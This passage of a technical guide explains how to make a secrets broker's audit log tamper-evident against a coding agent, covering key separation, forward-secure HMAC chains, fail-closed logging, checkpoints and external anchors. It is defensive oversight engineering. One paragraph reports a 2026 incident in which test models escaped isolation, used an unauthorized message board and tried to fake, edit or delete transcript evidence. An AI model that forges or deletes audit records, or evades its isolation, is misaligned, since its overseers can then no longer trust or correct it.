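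The broker starts `deploy.sh`, which the agent can edit. A child process normally runs under its parent's account, so the script would run as the broker, with access to the log key. Before the script starts, the broker has to switch the child to the agent's account or another account with few rights. It also has to close its own handle on the key file so that the child doesn't inherit it. The agent's account must not have administrator rights. Authy lists root access among the threats it doesn't protect against, because root can read the memory of any process.

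If the log is written on another machine, even root access on the agent's machine doesn't reveal the log key. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each of an agent's tool calls and logs the decision on a host for which the agent has no credentials. The policy check took at most 0.03 milliseconds, so the main delay is the trip over the network. In tests with two agent programs, however, the model sometimes also had its usual shell and file tools, and it used them without going through the gateway. Keeping the secrets on the gateway closes this gap for secret access, because a tool that bypasses the gateway then has no secret to use.

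A remote writer also removes the need for much of the cryptography below. Schneier and Kelsey (1998) point out in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* that a machine with a fast, reliable and permanent connection to a trusted one can simply send each entry there. Their method is for machines that are sometimes offline, such as a laptop on a train.

Hardware can keep the key on the same machine without exposing it to ordinary software. *EmLog* (Shepherd, Akram and Markantonakis, 2017) uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that runs selected programs separately from the main operating system. The operating system passes log entries to a program inside this environment, which computes the HMACs with keys that the operating system can't read. On an ARM development board, EmLog handled 430 to 625 entries a second and used five times the storage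 of an unprotected log. That speed is enough for a broker, which may write only a few records a minute.

If the hardware that holds the key tags any entry submitted by a program under the developer's account, the agent can get an altered record tagged without seeing the key. To prevent this, the owner has to restrict the tagging function to the broker's account. It also helps if the hardware stores the last record's number and won't tag another record with that number.

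A key management service, which stores keys on a provider's servers and uses them on request, needs the same restriction. A coding agent may already have cloud credentials to reach its model, and those credentials must not include permission to create tags. Unlike a shared key file, the service can let an auditor check tags without letting the auditor create them.

Such a service or a vault holds the master copy of the key, and a helper program writes it to a local file that Bernstein reads once at startup. Bernstein doesn't call the service for each entry because every log write would then wait for the network. This setup makes the key easier to replace, but the local file is as exposed as any other key file. Bernstein doesn't support signing inside a hardware security module, a device built to hold keys.

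| Where the key is | What the owner still has to protect | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| File under the developer's account | Everything that runs under that account | None |
| Service under its own account | Root access, and the account that child processes run under | Some setup on each machine |
| Writer on another machine | That machine and its administrators' credentials | A network trip for each request |
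| Trusted hardware | Access to the tagging function | Special hardware and code |
| Key management service | Credentials that allow tagging | A network call for each record |

For an agent on one developer's laptop, a separate account gives most of the benefit for the least work. A team that already runs a secrets server should write the log there.

### Deriving the log key from the vault's master key

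A secret store already has a master key that encrypts its secrets, and it can compute a log key from it instead of storing another one. Authy and nr-vault both do this with HKDF, a function built from HMAC that turns one key into several. HKDF takes the master key and a label, and a different label gives an unrelated key. nr-vault's *ADR-023* (2026), a design decision dated 28 March, gives the calculation, which in simplified form is:

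```
log key = HKDF(master key, "nr-vault-audit-hmac-v1")
```

Someone who steals only the log key can't work back to the master key. But Authy warns that anyone with a stolen keyfile may be able to decrypt the vault, and since the master key also yields the log key, the same thief could forge the log. Investigators would then have no reliable record of who used the secrets.

An auditor who checks the log with the master key could decrypt every secret in the store, so the owner should compute the log key and give the auditor only that key.

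Until the March decision, nr-vault chained its records with plain SHA-256. A security review found that someone with access to the database could change a record and recalculate the hashes. The designers had wanted to catch corruption and careless edits, and had left out a key so that the log could be checked on its own. New records have HMAC tags. The verifier chooses the method using each record's epoch number, which is 0 for the old hashes and 1 or more for HMAC.

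The verifier should keep its own note of where the HMAC records begin and reject any later record marked epoch 0, which could otherwise pass with a hash that needs no key. The owner should also save a copy of the old log before running the command that converts old records to HMAC, because the new tags can reveal only changes made after the conversion.

Deriving the log key from the vault's master key makes the log depend on the vault. When an administrator replaces the master key, the log key changes too, and nobody can check the old records unless someone has kept the old master key or the old log key. nr-vault's decision document lists both this problem and the new dependency as risks. Saving the old log key before replacing the master key keeps the old records checkable.

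### Temporary and default keys

tsafe generates a random log key each time a program opens its log, keeps the key in memory and never saves it. This leaves no key file to steal. It also leaves the owner with no way to check the log once the program has ended. If `DB_PASSWORD` turns up on a public website a week after the deployment, the HMACs in the log are useless as evidence about that week.

Even an intact log can fail verification. tsafe's verifier reads the whole file and checks it with the current session's key. If an earlier session wrote two or more entries, their HMACs came from a key that no longer exists, and the verifier reports a broken chain at the second entry. tsafe also stores each entry's HMAC in the next entry, so the newest entry has no HMAC on disk and someone could edit it unnoticed.

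A session key is useful if a verifier gets a copy at the start. The tool could encrypt the new key with the auditor's public key and send it to the auditor before writing the first record. tsafe's developers have put off another option, storing the key in the vault's keyring, to a later version.

Audex shows the opposite problem. If `AUDEX_HMAC_KEY` is unset, the program warns that the log uses a publicly known default key and that anyone with the source code can forge it. Such a log would be no better than a plain hash chain. But in the same version, the function that chooses the key derives one from the machine's own keystore, and the file contains no hardcoded default. The code that prints the warning only checks whether the variable is set.

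The log is therefore better protected than the warning suggests, though the keystore needs the same care as any key file. But an auditor who copies the log to another computer will get a different derived key there, and the verifier will report every tagged line as possible tampering. It will also report old lines this way if the owner responds to the warning by setting the variable, because it uses one key for the whole file. An owner should choose the key before the first record and keep a copy for the auditor.

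### Changing the key so that old records stay safe

Even a broker that does everything right can have its log key stolen. If it uses a single fixed key, the thief can rewrite the entire log. Forward integrity limits this damage because the current key can't be used to alter records from earlier periods.

Bellare and Yee (2001), in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography*, developed the idea in work that dates back to the 1990s. The broker divides time into periods and uses a new key in each. It computes the next key from the current one with a one-way function, then erases the current one:

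```
K(p+1) = SHA-256("next log key", K(p))
```

Computing K5 from K4 takes one hash. Recovering K4 from K5 would require inverting SHA-256, which nobody knows a practical way to do. Schneier and Kelsey use the same kind of step, but after every entry instead of at fixed times.

The verifier needs the first key, K1, to compute all the others. Anyone with K1 can forge every record, so it must not stay on the agent's machine. The broker has to send K1 to the verifier before logging begins and then erase its own copy. In Schneier and Kelsey's protocol, the logging machine encrypts the first key for a trusted machine and waits for a signed reply. The trusted machine then has evidence that a log exists, so nobody can later delete the entire file and claim that logging never started.

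### A key stolen in period 5

If hourly periods start at 10:00, period 5 runs from 14:00 to 15:00. The broker delivers `DB_PASSWORD` to process 4312 at 14:03 and writes record 1042. At 14:40, an intruder gets root access to the broker's machine and copies K5.

| Records written | Key | What the thief can do |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 to 14:00 | K1 to K4, already erased | Damage or delete records, but not create valid tags for changed ones |
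| 14:00 to 14:40 | K5 | Rewrite them with valid tags, including record 1042 |
| 14:40 to 15:00 | K5 | Write false records |
| After 15:00 | K6 and later, which follow from K5 | Write false records |

An auditor who learns when the theft happened can rely on the log up to 14:00. Record 1042 is no longer good evidence, although the broker wrote it 37 minutes before the intruder arrived. With 15-minute periods, the broker would have erased the key for that record at 14:15, and the record would be safe. If the broker changed the key after every record, record 1042 would be safe almost at once. Schneier and Kelsey note that an entry is still exposed if the intruder arrives after the machine has written it but before the machine has replaced the key.

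Each period also needs a closing record that gives the number of records so far and has a tag made with that period's key. Without one, a verifier couldn't be sure that no records were missing from the end of period 4, because the thief can use K5 to recompute the link between the two periods. The thief can't make a new closing record for period 4 without K4.

The scheme depends on erasing old keys completely. A backup of the key file or a virtual machine snapshot may still contain K2, and a thief who finds it can rewrite everything from period 2 onward. The owner should exclude the key from backups and snapshots.

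The log key still needs a separate account, even with forward integrity. If the agent can read the key file all day, it can copy K2 at 11:00 and compute K5 at any time after that. Forward integrity helps only when the separation holds for a while and then fails. *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006) quotes a message in which John Kelsey makes a similar point, that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them. An intruder who already controls the broker can make it give a false record a valid tag.

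EmLog limits the damage a stolen key can do to later periods as well as earlier ones. The trusted hardware holds a root key and uses it to create a fresh starting key for each group of periods. If a group had six periods, a thief with K5 could compute K6 but not K7, because K7 would come from the root key. Shepherd and colleagues added this because they expected programming errors even in trusted hardware. Without it, a single leaked key would expose all later periods until somebody gave the device a new root key.

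### Sealing in systemd's journal

An owner can get forward integrity without writing any code by using journald, the systemd logging service that comes with many Linux distributions. The administrator generates the keys and stores a verification key on another machine. Journald then seals each finished stretch of the log with HMAC and moves to the next key, for example every 15 minutes. Its key generator lets a verifier compute the key for any period without computing all the keys in between.

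*Secure Logging in between Theory and Practice* (Dörre and Ottenhues) reports three weaknesses in systemd version 252. The most serious allowed an intruder with the current key to forge records for any time in the past without an error from the verification tool, which sealing should prevent. Because of the other two, the tool could miss that records were gone from the end of a log, and some filtered views could leave out records that were still in the file.

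The flaws were in how journald used HMAC and the key generator and in what its verifier checked, not in HMAC or the generator themselves. Dörre and Ottenhues proposed patches and a stricter scheme, in which the verifier requires a final seal for every period and an unbroken sequence of seal numbers. The verifier also requires each record's time to fall within the period whose key sealed it. A broker's verifier needs that last check too. In the example above, a record dated 12:30 with a valid tag from K5 must fail, because only K3 was in use at 12:30.

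systemd's developers reportedly denied that any of the findings was a vulnerability, according to the public entries for version 253: OSV's *CVE-2023-31439* (2023) on forged past events, OSV's *CVE-2023-31438* (2023) on truncation, and INCIBE's *CVE-2023-31437* (2023) on hidden messages. Linux distributions have treated them differently. ALT Linux's *ALT-PU-2023-7891-2* (2023) lists the forgery problem as closed and links to a change in systemd's code. Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-31437* (2023) marks the hidden-message problem as "not-affected", but the only reason in its note is that the developers dispute it. An owner who wants to rely on sealing should find out whether the installed version includes the fixes, and then alter a copy of an old sealed file and run the verifier on it.

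Even with correct code, sealing can't protect log entries from the period in which the break-in happens. According to its *secure-logging* manual, the logging program syslog-ng leaves a much shorter period exposed by encrypting each entry with its own key, deriving the next key from that key and immediately discarding the old one.

### What changing the key for every record costs

Speed is a concern for kernel traces, such as those that record which processes inherited `DB_PASSWORD`, because the kernel can produce thousands of events a second. These traces are also where changing the key quickly matters most, because an intruder's actions on the way to root access leave entries in the log, which the intruder may then try to remove. Some tracers queue entries before protecting them, and an intruder with root access can change the queue.

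*Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) presents Nitro, a tracer that tags each entry inside the kernel and replaces the key right after. Each processor core has its own key, so the cores don't wait for one another. Nitro keeps 48 bytes of secret data per core, while an earlier system, KennyLoggings, prepared about 3.2 MB of keys in advance. A smaller secret is harder to extract through side channels, such as the timing of memory accesses.

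In seven stress tests, each repeated 30 times with 16 threads on a 36-core virtual machine, Nitro lost between 0% and 2.17% of the log data. QuickLog2, the fastest earlier system with the same kind of protection, lost between 31% and 98%, mostly because the standard Linux audit service underneath it drops entries when it can't keep up. Lost entries are themselves a security problem, because nobody can find an exposure in the log if its entry was dropped.

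QuickLog2 increased processor time by 15.9% to 895.1%. Zhao and colleagues report that Nitro improved on existing systems by 10 to 25 times in stress tests and by 2 to 10 times in more ordinary work, such as web browsing. With their chosen settings, Nitro's average overhead in those stress tests stayed below 32%, which is still noticeable on a busy build server. Nitro uses a lighter function than HMAC-SHA256 to fit the kernel's limits on eBPF programs. Its tags are 64 bits long, which Zhao and colleagues chose in light of their security proof.

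A broker that releases a few secrets a minute can use HMAC-SHA256 with a new key for every record. The extra hash that produces each key takes about a microsecond. Saving the new key takes more care, because the broker may crash after it writes a record but before it saves the next key. If the broker stores the record number with the key, it can compare that number with the end of the log when it restarts and move the key forward if necessary.

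### Replacing the key without losing old evidence

Evolving a stolen key doesn't make it safe again, because the thief can evolve it too. The owner has to rotate the log key, which means replacing it with a new random one. Bernstein's documentation recommends rotating once a year, after a theft, and when someone who knew the key leaves the company, but not weekly, since each rotation splits the chain.

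Bernstein's procedure has five steps:

1. Stop the program.
2. Verify the existing log and store a hash that covers all its files.
3. Move the log to a read-only archive.
4. Install the new key.
5. Start the program again, which begins a new chain from zeros.

The owner must keep the old key to verify the old log. Storing the key separately from the archive is safer, because anyone who gets both the key and a writable copy of the archive can produce a convincing altered version. Bernstein's guide instead suggests keeping the two together.

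A new chain that starts from zeros has no connection to the old one, so an auditor can't tell from the new log that an older one should exist. The broker can preserve the connection by starting the new chain with a record like this (the values are invented):

```
seq        1843
action     rotate_log_key
old_key    log-key-3
new_key    log-key-4
last_seq   1842
last_tag   9c41e07b...
```

The names identify the keys without revealing them. The new key's tag covers this record, so someone who later steals the old key can't change the final tag of the old chain without causing a mismatch. The verifier should take its list of keys, and the range of records each key covers, from its own configuration and not from the log. It should refuse a retired key for any record after that key's range.

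If someone stole the old key before the rotation, its tags can't show which of the old records are genuine. This puts every record under a fixed key in doubt, but with an evolving key, only those from the start of the period in which the theft occurred. The owner has to compare the doubtful records with a copy made before the theft. Computing new tags for them would make any forgeries look valid, and Bernstein's guide warns against rewriting HMACs to repair a broken chain because it destroys the evidence.

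### Who can check the log, and who can forge it

So far the auditor has needed the log key, and could therefore forge the log as easily as the broker can. That is acceptable inside one company, but awkward if a customer wants to check how an agent used the customer's database password, because the company would have to give the customer a key they could use to rewrite the log.

A digital signature separates the ability to verify records from the ability to create them, because the auditor needs only the public key. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) applies signatures to logs with forward integrity, and Kelsey wrote in the 2006 message that signatures make such logs far more practical. A signature also makes it hard for the company to claim that the customer wrote a record. But the company still has the private key and can sign a false log from start to finish.

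A third design uses no keys. Help Net Security's *Halo-record* describes a small Python package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls and approvals in a chain of plain hashes. A customer can check the file without a key or an account. Anyone who can write to a plain hash chain can also rewrite it, so someone outside the company has to store the record count and the latest hash regularly. aiAuthZ's own log is also a keyless chain and needs the same kind of outside copy, or anchor, to reveal a complete rewrite.

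| Method | Who can check the log | Who could rewrite it if no outside copy exists |
|---|---|---|
| HMAC chain | Holders of the log key | Holders of the log key, including the auditor |
| Digital signatures | Anyone with the public key | The holder of the private key |
| Keyless hash chain | Anyone | Anyone who can write to the file |

HMAC is simple and sufficient if only the broker's own company reads the log. If outsiders will read it, the broker can keep its HMAC chain and also sign each block of records, as EmLog does. EmLog signs the block's HMACs, so an outsider can confirm which device produced them but would need the secret keys to check that the records match. If the broker signs a plain hash of the records instead, the outsider can check the contents as well.

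Some signature schemes designed for logs save space by combining many signatures into one. Shepherd and colleagues report that attacks on several of these, LogFAS and two variants of FssAgg, recovered the secret keys and allowed forgery. A broker signs too few records to gain much from the saved space, and a standard scheme such as Ed25519 is safer.

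## Making sure no record goes missing

A verifier with the right key can confirm that every record in the log is genuine, but not that the log is complete. Each tag covers only its own record and earlier ones, so the chain doesn't reveal the loss of the newest records. If record 1042, the delivery of the database password to `deploy.sh`, disappears from the end, the log is the same as it was just before the broker wrote that record. If record 1041, the grant, is also missing, the log has no sign that `deploy.sh` ever got the password.

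A crash or power failure can destroy records not yet saved to disk, and someone can deliberately truncate the log by cutting records off the end. The remaining file may be identical in both cases, but the remedies differ. The broker guards against crashes by saving each record to disk before it releases the secret. Detecting truncation requires keeping a note of the log's length somewhere else.

### Writing the record before releasing the secret

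A fail-closed broker refuses to release a secret when it can't record the release. For `deploy.sh`, it works in this order:

1. Check the request and append the decision to the log as record 1041.
2. Flush the record to disk, and wait for the operating system to confirm it.
3. Start `deploy.sh` with the password in its environment.
4. Append record 1042 with the outcome and the process's identity, and flush again.

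If step 1 or 2 fails, the broker returns an error and withholds the password. If step 4 fails, the broker has already released the password, so it should release nothing more until it can write to the log again.

The flush matters because an ordinary write only copies the record into the operating system's memory, and the operating system writes it to disk some seconds later. In the meantime, the record would survive a crash of the broker but not a power failure. A program calls `fsync` to flush the data to disk immediately. When the broker starts a new log file, it also has to flush the directory, or the whole file may be missing after a power failure.

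In this order, a crash between steps 3 and 4 loses the process's identity. A launcher can avoid that by making the child, process 4312, wait between fork and execve. The broker writes and flushes a record that identifies the child before letting it call execve with the password in its environment. Because this record covers only the planned call, the broker still adds the outcome later.

*Janus* (Arslan, 2026) calls this order "evidence before effect". The Janus system keeps a signed log of an agent's proposed steps and the decisions about them. If the agent reaches its tools through Janus's MCP gateway, Janus holds each controlled action until the record is on disk. If the agent uses the Python library instead, the agent's own program runs the action, and Janus can't stop it from going ahead after a refusal. A broker has more control, because the program doesn't have the password until the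 broker supplies it.

Several drafts on the IETF's site also call for records made before an action. The August 2026 version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), a proposed log format, adds a field for whether the program wrote the record before, during or after the action. Under this format, a refusal needs a record from before the action, because a later one can't prove that a policy check stopped anything. In systems that EU law classifies as high-risk, every action that changes something outside the agent, such as a database write, also needs a record from before the action.

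*A SCITT Profile for Pre-Execution AI Action Authorization Records* (Munoz, 2026) ties the authorization decision to the exact bytes of the request. The IETF's *Decision Records* (2026) defines a signed record for both allowed and denied requests. *Authorization Receipts for High-Risk Agent Actions* (Schrock, 2026) has the approver sign each action before it runs. None of these drafts is a standard yet.

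### What best-effort logging can lose

With best-effort logging, a system tries to write the record but releases the secret even if the write fails. SecretSpec and Elastic's hook work like this. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) lists other examples. NovaFabric, a recorder for agent runs, drops events when its collector is unreachable. The policy engine Open Policy Agent keeps its decision logs in memory and drops the oldest entries when the buffer is full. The operators of a language-model gateway reported that their first background audit queue silently lost data in production.

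Beshane (2026) points out in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* that if a program answers before any write has finished, a crash right after the answer destroys the only evidence. A background thread changes how long this risk lasts but doesn't remove it, and a faster queue can't remove it either.

| Event | Best-effort broker | Fail-closed broker |
|---|---|---|
| The disk is full | Releases the secret without a record | Refuses the request |
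| Power fails just after a release | May lose the record | Keeps the record of the grant |
| The disk is slow | Releases the secret at once | Makes the caller wait |

An owner can decide for each secret whether to block access when logging fails. Shaw describes Tracekit, an audit system for agents that divides tools into two classes. When the program that signs its records is unreachable, Tracekit blocks the tools in the closed class. Tools in the open class still run, and the signer later adds a signed record of the gap. A broker could likewise withhold the production database password until logging resumes, but release a test server's key and record the gap afterwards.

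With a fail-closed broker, anyone who can fill the disk can stop every deployment. The log should therefore have its own reserved space, with an alert well before that space runs out.

### A test with 13 kinds of failure

Shaw tested whether this order of steps keeps a log complete when something fails. The test used Oathpost, a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy. Oathpost controls calls instead of secrets, but its decisions correspond to a broker's grants. It adds each decision to a hash chain in a PostgreSQL database, with a separate chain for each customer organization, or tenant. It answers only after the database has committed the record to disk. If anything fails before then, it returns the HTTP error 503, "service unavailable", instead of a decision.

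In each run, a test client sent 30 requests a second for 75 seconds. For most faults, Shaw broke something after 20 seconds and repaired it after 40. The 13 faults were:

- stopping, killing or freezing the database
- cutting the network to the database, either with the held data delivered afterwards or with every connection reset
- slowing that network by 50 or 250 milliseconds in each direction
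- filling the storage for the log
- killing the decision service, three times per run
- killing or freezing the policy engine
- killing or freezing the cache that holds request counters.

Shaw repeated each fault five times and added five runs without a fault, for a total of 70. The client kept its own list of the answers it received. A separate program then compared this list with the chain, because the chain alone can't show that its last records are missing.

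Of 155,946 requests, 125,112 received a decision, 29,166 received a 503 and 1,668 got no answer. Every returned decision was in the chain exactly once, with the outcome the client had received. Every record matched a request, and all 70 chains verified. When the storage filled up, Oathpost continued for a few seconds in the remaining 512 KB and then refused all requests. Service resumed within a second of Shaw freeing the space.

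To test whether the checker could detect lost records, Shaw switched PostgreSQL to asynchronous commit, which reports a record as saved before it is on disk, and killed the database in five more runs. The checker found 7 decisions that clients had received but the chain had lost, with at least one in every run. All five chains still verified despite the losses. Clients had received these decisions between 2 milliseconds before and 75 milliseconds after the kill command. An owner who keeps a log in PostgreSQL should therefore leave `synchronous_commit` on, which is the default.

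The control makes the main result much more convincing, but the test covered only five runs of each fault, on one laptop, and Shaw built both Oathpost and the checker. Shaw killed programs but never cut the power, so the test depends on the disk having actually stored what it reported as stored.

Tracekit's developers ran a similar test, according to Shaw. They killed the program 30 times in each of two modes, one that acknowledges a record after an ordinary write and one that waits for the flush, and lost no acknowledged record in either. But killing a program doesn't erase what the operating system holds in memory, so the test can't show what the mode without a flush would lose in a power failure, as the developers concede.

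### "Recorded" does not mean "ran"

Shaw's faults also left many records of decisions that the client did not receive in time. In 287 cases the client got no answer although the chain contained a decision. Another 4,548 decisions, or 3.6% of those returned, arrived after the two-second timeout in Oathpost's client library. One request received a 503 because the connection broke after the database had saved the decision but before the confirmation arrived.

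A client that fails closed wouldn't have run any of these calls, yet the chain may contain an "allow" for them. No order of steps can prevent this, because something can always fail after the record is saved and before the client receives the answer. Likewise, a grant in the broker's log doesn't prove that the client received the secret.

In 20 more runs, Shaw sent 17,810 calls through the client library and recorded which ones ran. Every fail-closed call that ran had a recorded permission. But when Shaw killed the cache, 65 fail-open calls got two records. The client had stopped waiting for a decision, run the call and logged that it had none, while Oathpost was still recording one. Anyone adding up permitted and unchecked calls would count these 65 twice.

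Shaw suggests two untested remedies. The client can send its deadline with the request, so that the service refuses once the deadline has passed. The client can also refer to the decision it was waiting for when it notes that it gave up. In the `deploy.sh` example, the note and the decision could both contain the correlation number `r-5d20`.

If the broker saves a grant but the caller receives an error, the caller may retry, and the log would then contain two grants for one deployment. Shaw read Oathpost's code and concluded that this could happen there, because Oathpost stores the request's number separately from the decision. Saving both in a single database transaction fixes this. Beshane's prototype returns the original decision when it receives an exact repeat, and rejects a request that reuses a number with different content.

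Oathpost's guarantee also depends on its settings. By default, a client that gets no answer runs the call anyway and records the gap, so an administrator has to turn on fail-closed behavior.

### What waiting for the disk costs

Across five repetitions, one Oathpost tenant could get a median of 58.5 decisions a second (range 19.4 to 63.9) with 99% of answers arriving within half a second. The lock that keeps the chain in order limits this rate. Each append holds the lock for about 13 milliseconds, so one chain can take only about 77 records a second, however many agents are waiting.

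The flush accounts for about 2.5 of those 13 milliseconds. Shaw estimates that messages between Oathpost and the database take another 4.5, and most of the rest is probably work on the record itself. Asynchronous commit raised the median from 58.5 to just 59.6 decisions a second, so giving up durability would have barely improved speed. Distance from the database matters far more. Oathpost returned only about one decision a second when Shaw added 100 milliseconds to each exchange with the database.

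Beshane measured a much larger difference. On an Apple M4 Pro, the prototype handled 27,193 requests a second without waiting for the disk and about 242 when it flushed each record. The median delay rose from 0.14 to 16 milliseconds. The prototype writes to local files without a database, so the flush accounts for nearly all of the delay. Extra threads didn't help, because only one can append at a time. Eight threads handled requests at the same rate as one, but each request waited about 32 milliseconds instead of 4.

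These delays are negligible for a broker that releases a few secrets a minute. A busier broker can let several requests share one flush, as Janus does, with every caller waiting until it finishes. Separate chains also help; four Oathpost tenants together completed about 3.1 times as many decisions as one.

### Restarting after a crash

A crash can leave an incomplete record at the end of the log. When Beshane's prototype restarts, it removes that record, but it refuses to open the log if a complete record is damaged or a record number is missing. Removing the incomplete record is safe if the program flushes each record to disk before answering the request, because a request whose record is incomplete was never answered. Opening and checking 100,000 records took about two-thirds of a second.

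If a write fails at runtime, the prototype stops, because moving on to the next number would leave a gap that an auditor could later mistake for a deletion.

A broker should also log each restart, with the number of the last complete record and a note of any fragment it removed. This helps an investigator decide whether a crash could explain a missing record. Suppose the database's log shows that `psql` logged in at 14:03, but the broker's log has no grant for that time. If the broker flushes every grant record to disk before delivering the secret, a crash is a poor explanation. More likely, someone removed the record or restored an old copy of the log, the disk failed, or `psql` got the password without the broker.

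### Checkpoints and the window of exposure

Flushing doesn't protect a record from someone who deletes it afterwards. For that, the broker makes checkpoints, which are authenticated statements of the log's length and latest tag at a given time (the values here are invented):

```
checkpoint  88
time        2026-12-01T14:10:00Z
last_seq    1061
last_tag    5be207a1...
```

A verifier with this checkpoint checks that the log contains record 1061 with that tag. If the log ends at record 1041, at least 20 records are missing. The broker should number its checkpoints and make them on schedule, even when nothing has happened, so that a missing checkpoint is a warning.

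A verification procedure can easily omit this check. The first version of *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, March 2026) lists steps for checking the records' links, signatures and times, but none for checking how many records there should be. Arslan notes that a shortened export from Janus passes as a shorter log unless its manifest is signed or the auditor has the latest hash from another source.

Records written since the last checkpoint are still exposed:

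```
records at risk = records per minute × minutes between checkpoints
```

Suppose the broker releases six secrets a minute and writes two records for each, while a kernel trace produces 100 records a second. Just before the next checkpoint, the number of exposed records would be:

| Log | Every minute | Every 10 minutes | Every hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, 12 records a minute | 12 | 120 | 720 |
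| Kernel trace, 6,000 records a minute | 6,000 | 60,000 | 360,000 |

With checkpoints at 14:00 and 14:10, record 1042 is exposed to undetected deletion from 14:03 until 14:10. If someone removes it and everything after it at 14:06, the remaining log still matches the 14:00 checkpoint, whereas the same deletion at 14:12 conflicts with the 14:10 checkpoint. In Shaw's exports, up to several hundred events at a time had no checkpoint yet.

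The broker can also make an extra checkpoint immediately after it releases an important secret. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) recommends such immediate protection for events like privilege changes and human approvals, and periodic batches for routine events.

A broker that runs continuously can also detect truncation with little overhead by keeping the last record's number and tag in memory and raising an alarm if the end of the file doesn't match. If it relied on the file alone and someone deleted every record after 1041, it would number the next record 1042, which would hide the deletion.

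### Aggregate tags

Truncation works because the shorter log still has a valid final tag, the one stored with record 1041. Ma and Tsudik, who according to Shaw named the truncation attack, developed a method called FssAgg that removes this tag. In its simplest form, the logger combines each new tag with a running total:

```
A(i) = H(A(i-1), tag(i))
```

It then erases the old total and the individual tag, and replaces the key so that nobody can recompute them. To remove record 1042 without being detected, someone would need A(1041), which no longer exists. This version uses only HMAC and a hash function, unlike the broken FssAgg variants in the previous section, which were signature schemes.

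One altered record makes the whole log fail verification without showing where the change is. Anyone who copied the log and its total at 14:00 can also restore both at 15:00. Beshane's prototype can be rolled back in the same way, because an older copy of its log is still internally valid. Only information kept elsewhere can reveal that a newer version existed.

### History trees

An auditor with checkpoints from 14:00 and 14:10 may want to confirm that the later log extends the earlier one and doesn't replace part of it. With an HMAC chain, the auditor needs the log key and every record in between. Crosby and Wallach's history tree lets the auditor check this with much less information.

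A history tree is a kind of Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. For four records with the hashes h1 to h4, the calculation is:

```
root = H( H(h1, h2), H(h3, h4) )
```

To prove that record 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the record, h4 and H(h1, h2). The auditor hashes the record, recomputes the root and compares it with the one in the checkpoint. For a log of a million records, the proof needs about 20 hashes. A proof of similar size shows that the tree from 14:10 contains everything in the tree from 14:00.

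A broker can keep its HMAC chain and put the root of such a tree in each checkpoint. This is useful if a customer is allowed to see only the records about its own password. For an internal auditor who can read the whole log, recomputing a few thousand tags a day is simpler.

### Keeping checkpoints out of the agent's reach

Someone who can shorten the log can usually also delete a checkpoint stored beside it. An anchor is a copy of a checkpoint kept where neither the agent nor the log's operator can change it.

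An incident at OpenAI in 2026 shows why the location matters. Models in an internal cybersecurity test got around their isolation and accessed outside systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. According to Brömme, an investigation by METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorized message board. The investigators also documented attempts to fake, edit or delete transcript evidence. An anchor could have revealed changes to anything anchored before the agents tampered with it, though it would not have stopped them.

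The right place for an anchor depends on who has to trust it. *Agent Flight Recorder* compares several options:

- For audits inside one company, storage that blocks changes and deletions is enough. Kodathala's gateway, for example, can return its latest hash for the operator to put in a locked cloud storage bucket.
- If two organizations have agreed on an auditor, they can use a transparency log, which is an append-only log that outsiders can check, or an authority that signs hashes with the time.
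- A public blockchain is worth the trouble when the parties to a dispute have not agreed on anyone to trust.

*Agent Flight Recorder* itself uses a blockchain. It groups events into epochs, computes a Merkle root M(t) for each and links it to the epoch before:

```
R(t) = H(M(t), R(t-1))
```

Only the 32-byte result and a reference to the previous one go on the blockchain. If an operator deletes a whole epoch, the next result no longer matches the one before it. If the operator publishes two results for the same epoch, the earlier one counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

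With 100 events per epoch, anchoring 100,000 events cost $2.30, or about a quarter of a cent per anchor. The broker in the table above would write 17,280 records a day, and anchoring them would cost about 40 cents. The blockchain doesn't store the records, so the owner has to preserve the log. Anchoring also doesn't cover events that never reached the recorder.

An anchor can also give outsiders proof of a particular record. *Accountability of Things* (Koisser and Sadeghi, 2023) describes an outside "log notary" for devices with unreliable connections, such as smart locks. The device sends the notary a hash and time for each event, and the notary publishes one tree root an hour. Anyone who dealt with the device can get a receipt proving that the event was in the log, even if the device later loses the record. The notary keeps only about 8 KB per device per hour but can locate a change in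 the log to within a second. A database's owner could collect a similar receipt each time the database's password is given out.

### Deleting old records without breaking the chain

Owners usually split a growing log into files and eventually delete the oldest. If the chain continues from each file to the next, a missing file in the middle breaks it. The broker should close the old file and open the new one itself, because some rotation tools copy the file and then empty the original, which loses anything the broker writes between those two steps.

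Deleting the oldest records needs an extra step, because a verifier that starts from zero bytes will report an error at the first remaining record. Suppose the owner wants to delete records 1 to 900:

1. Verify the log up to record 900.
2. Append a record of the planned deletion that includes the number 900 and that record's tag.
3. Anchor a checkpoint that covers the new record.
4. Delete records 1 to 900.

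The verifier now starts from the tag of record 900 and checks that this tag matches the deletion record. If someone deletes more records, so that the log starts at record 1043, the starting point no longer matches the deletion record.

Sometimes an owner has to erase personal data from the middle of a log, such as Alice's name or the reason she gave. Kodathala's gateway, aiAuthZ, makes this possible because its chain covers a hash of sensitive content rather than the content itself. When the retention period ends, the gateway clears the encrypted content, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain. The decision and its outcome remain, and the chain still verifies. Backups may still hold the erased content, but if each record's content has its own encryption key, the owner can make every copy unreadable by destroying that key.

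Sharif's format similarly replaces an erased record with a "tombstone" and can keep a SHA-256 hash of the original content. But a plain hash can reveal content that is easy to guess, such as an employee's name. To prevent this, the broker can add a random value to the content before hashing it, store that value with the content and erase both together.

Legal duties may limit how early an owner can delete records. The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to support automatic event logging throughout their lifetime, and their providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. According to Shaw, a 2026 amendment moved the starting dates for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Arslan gives 2 December 2027 for systems that assess people's creditworthiness. The August 2026 date in Sharif's draft is therefore outdated. Whether the Act covers a broker's log depends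 on what the agent does, so an owner should check before setting a retention period under six months.

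## Verifying the log and answering questions from it

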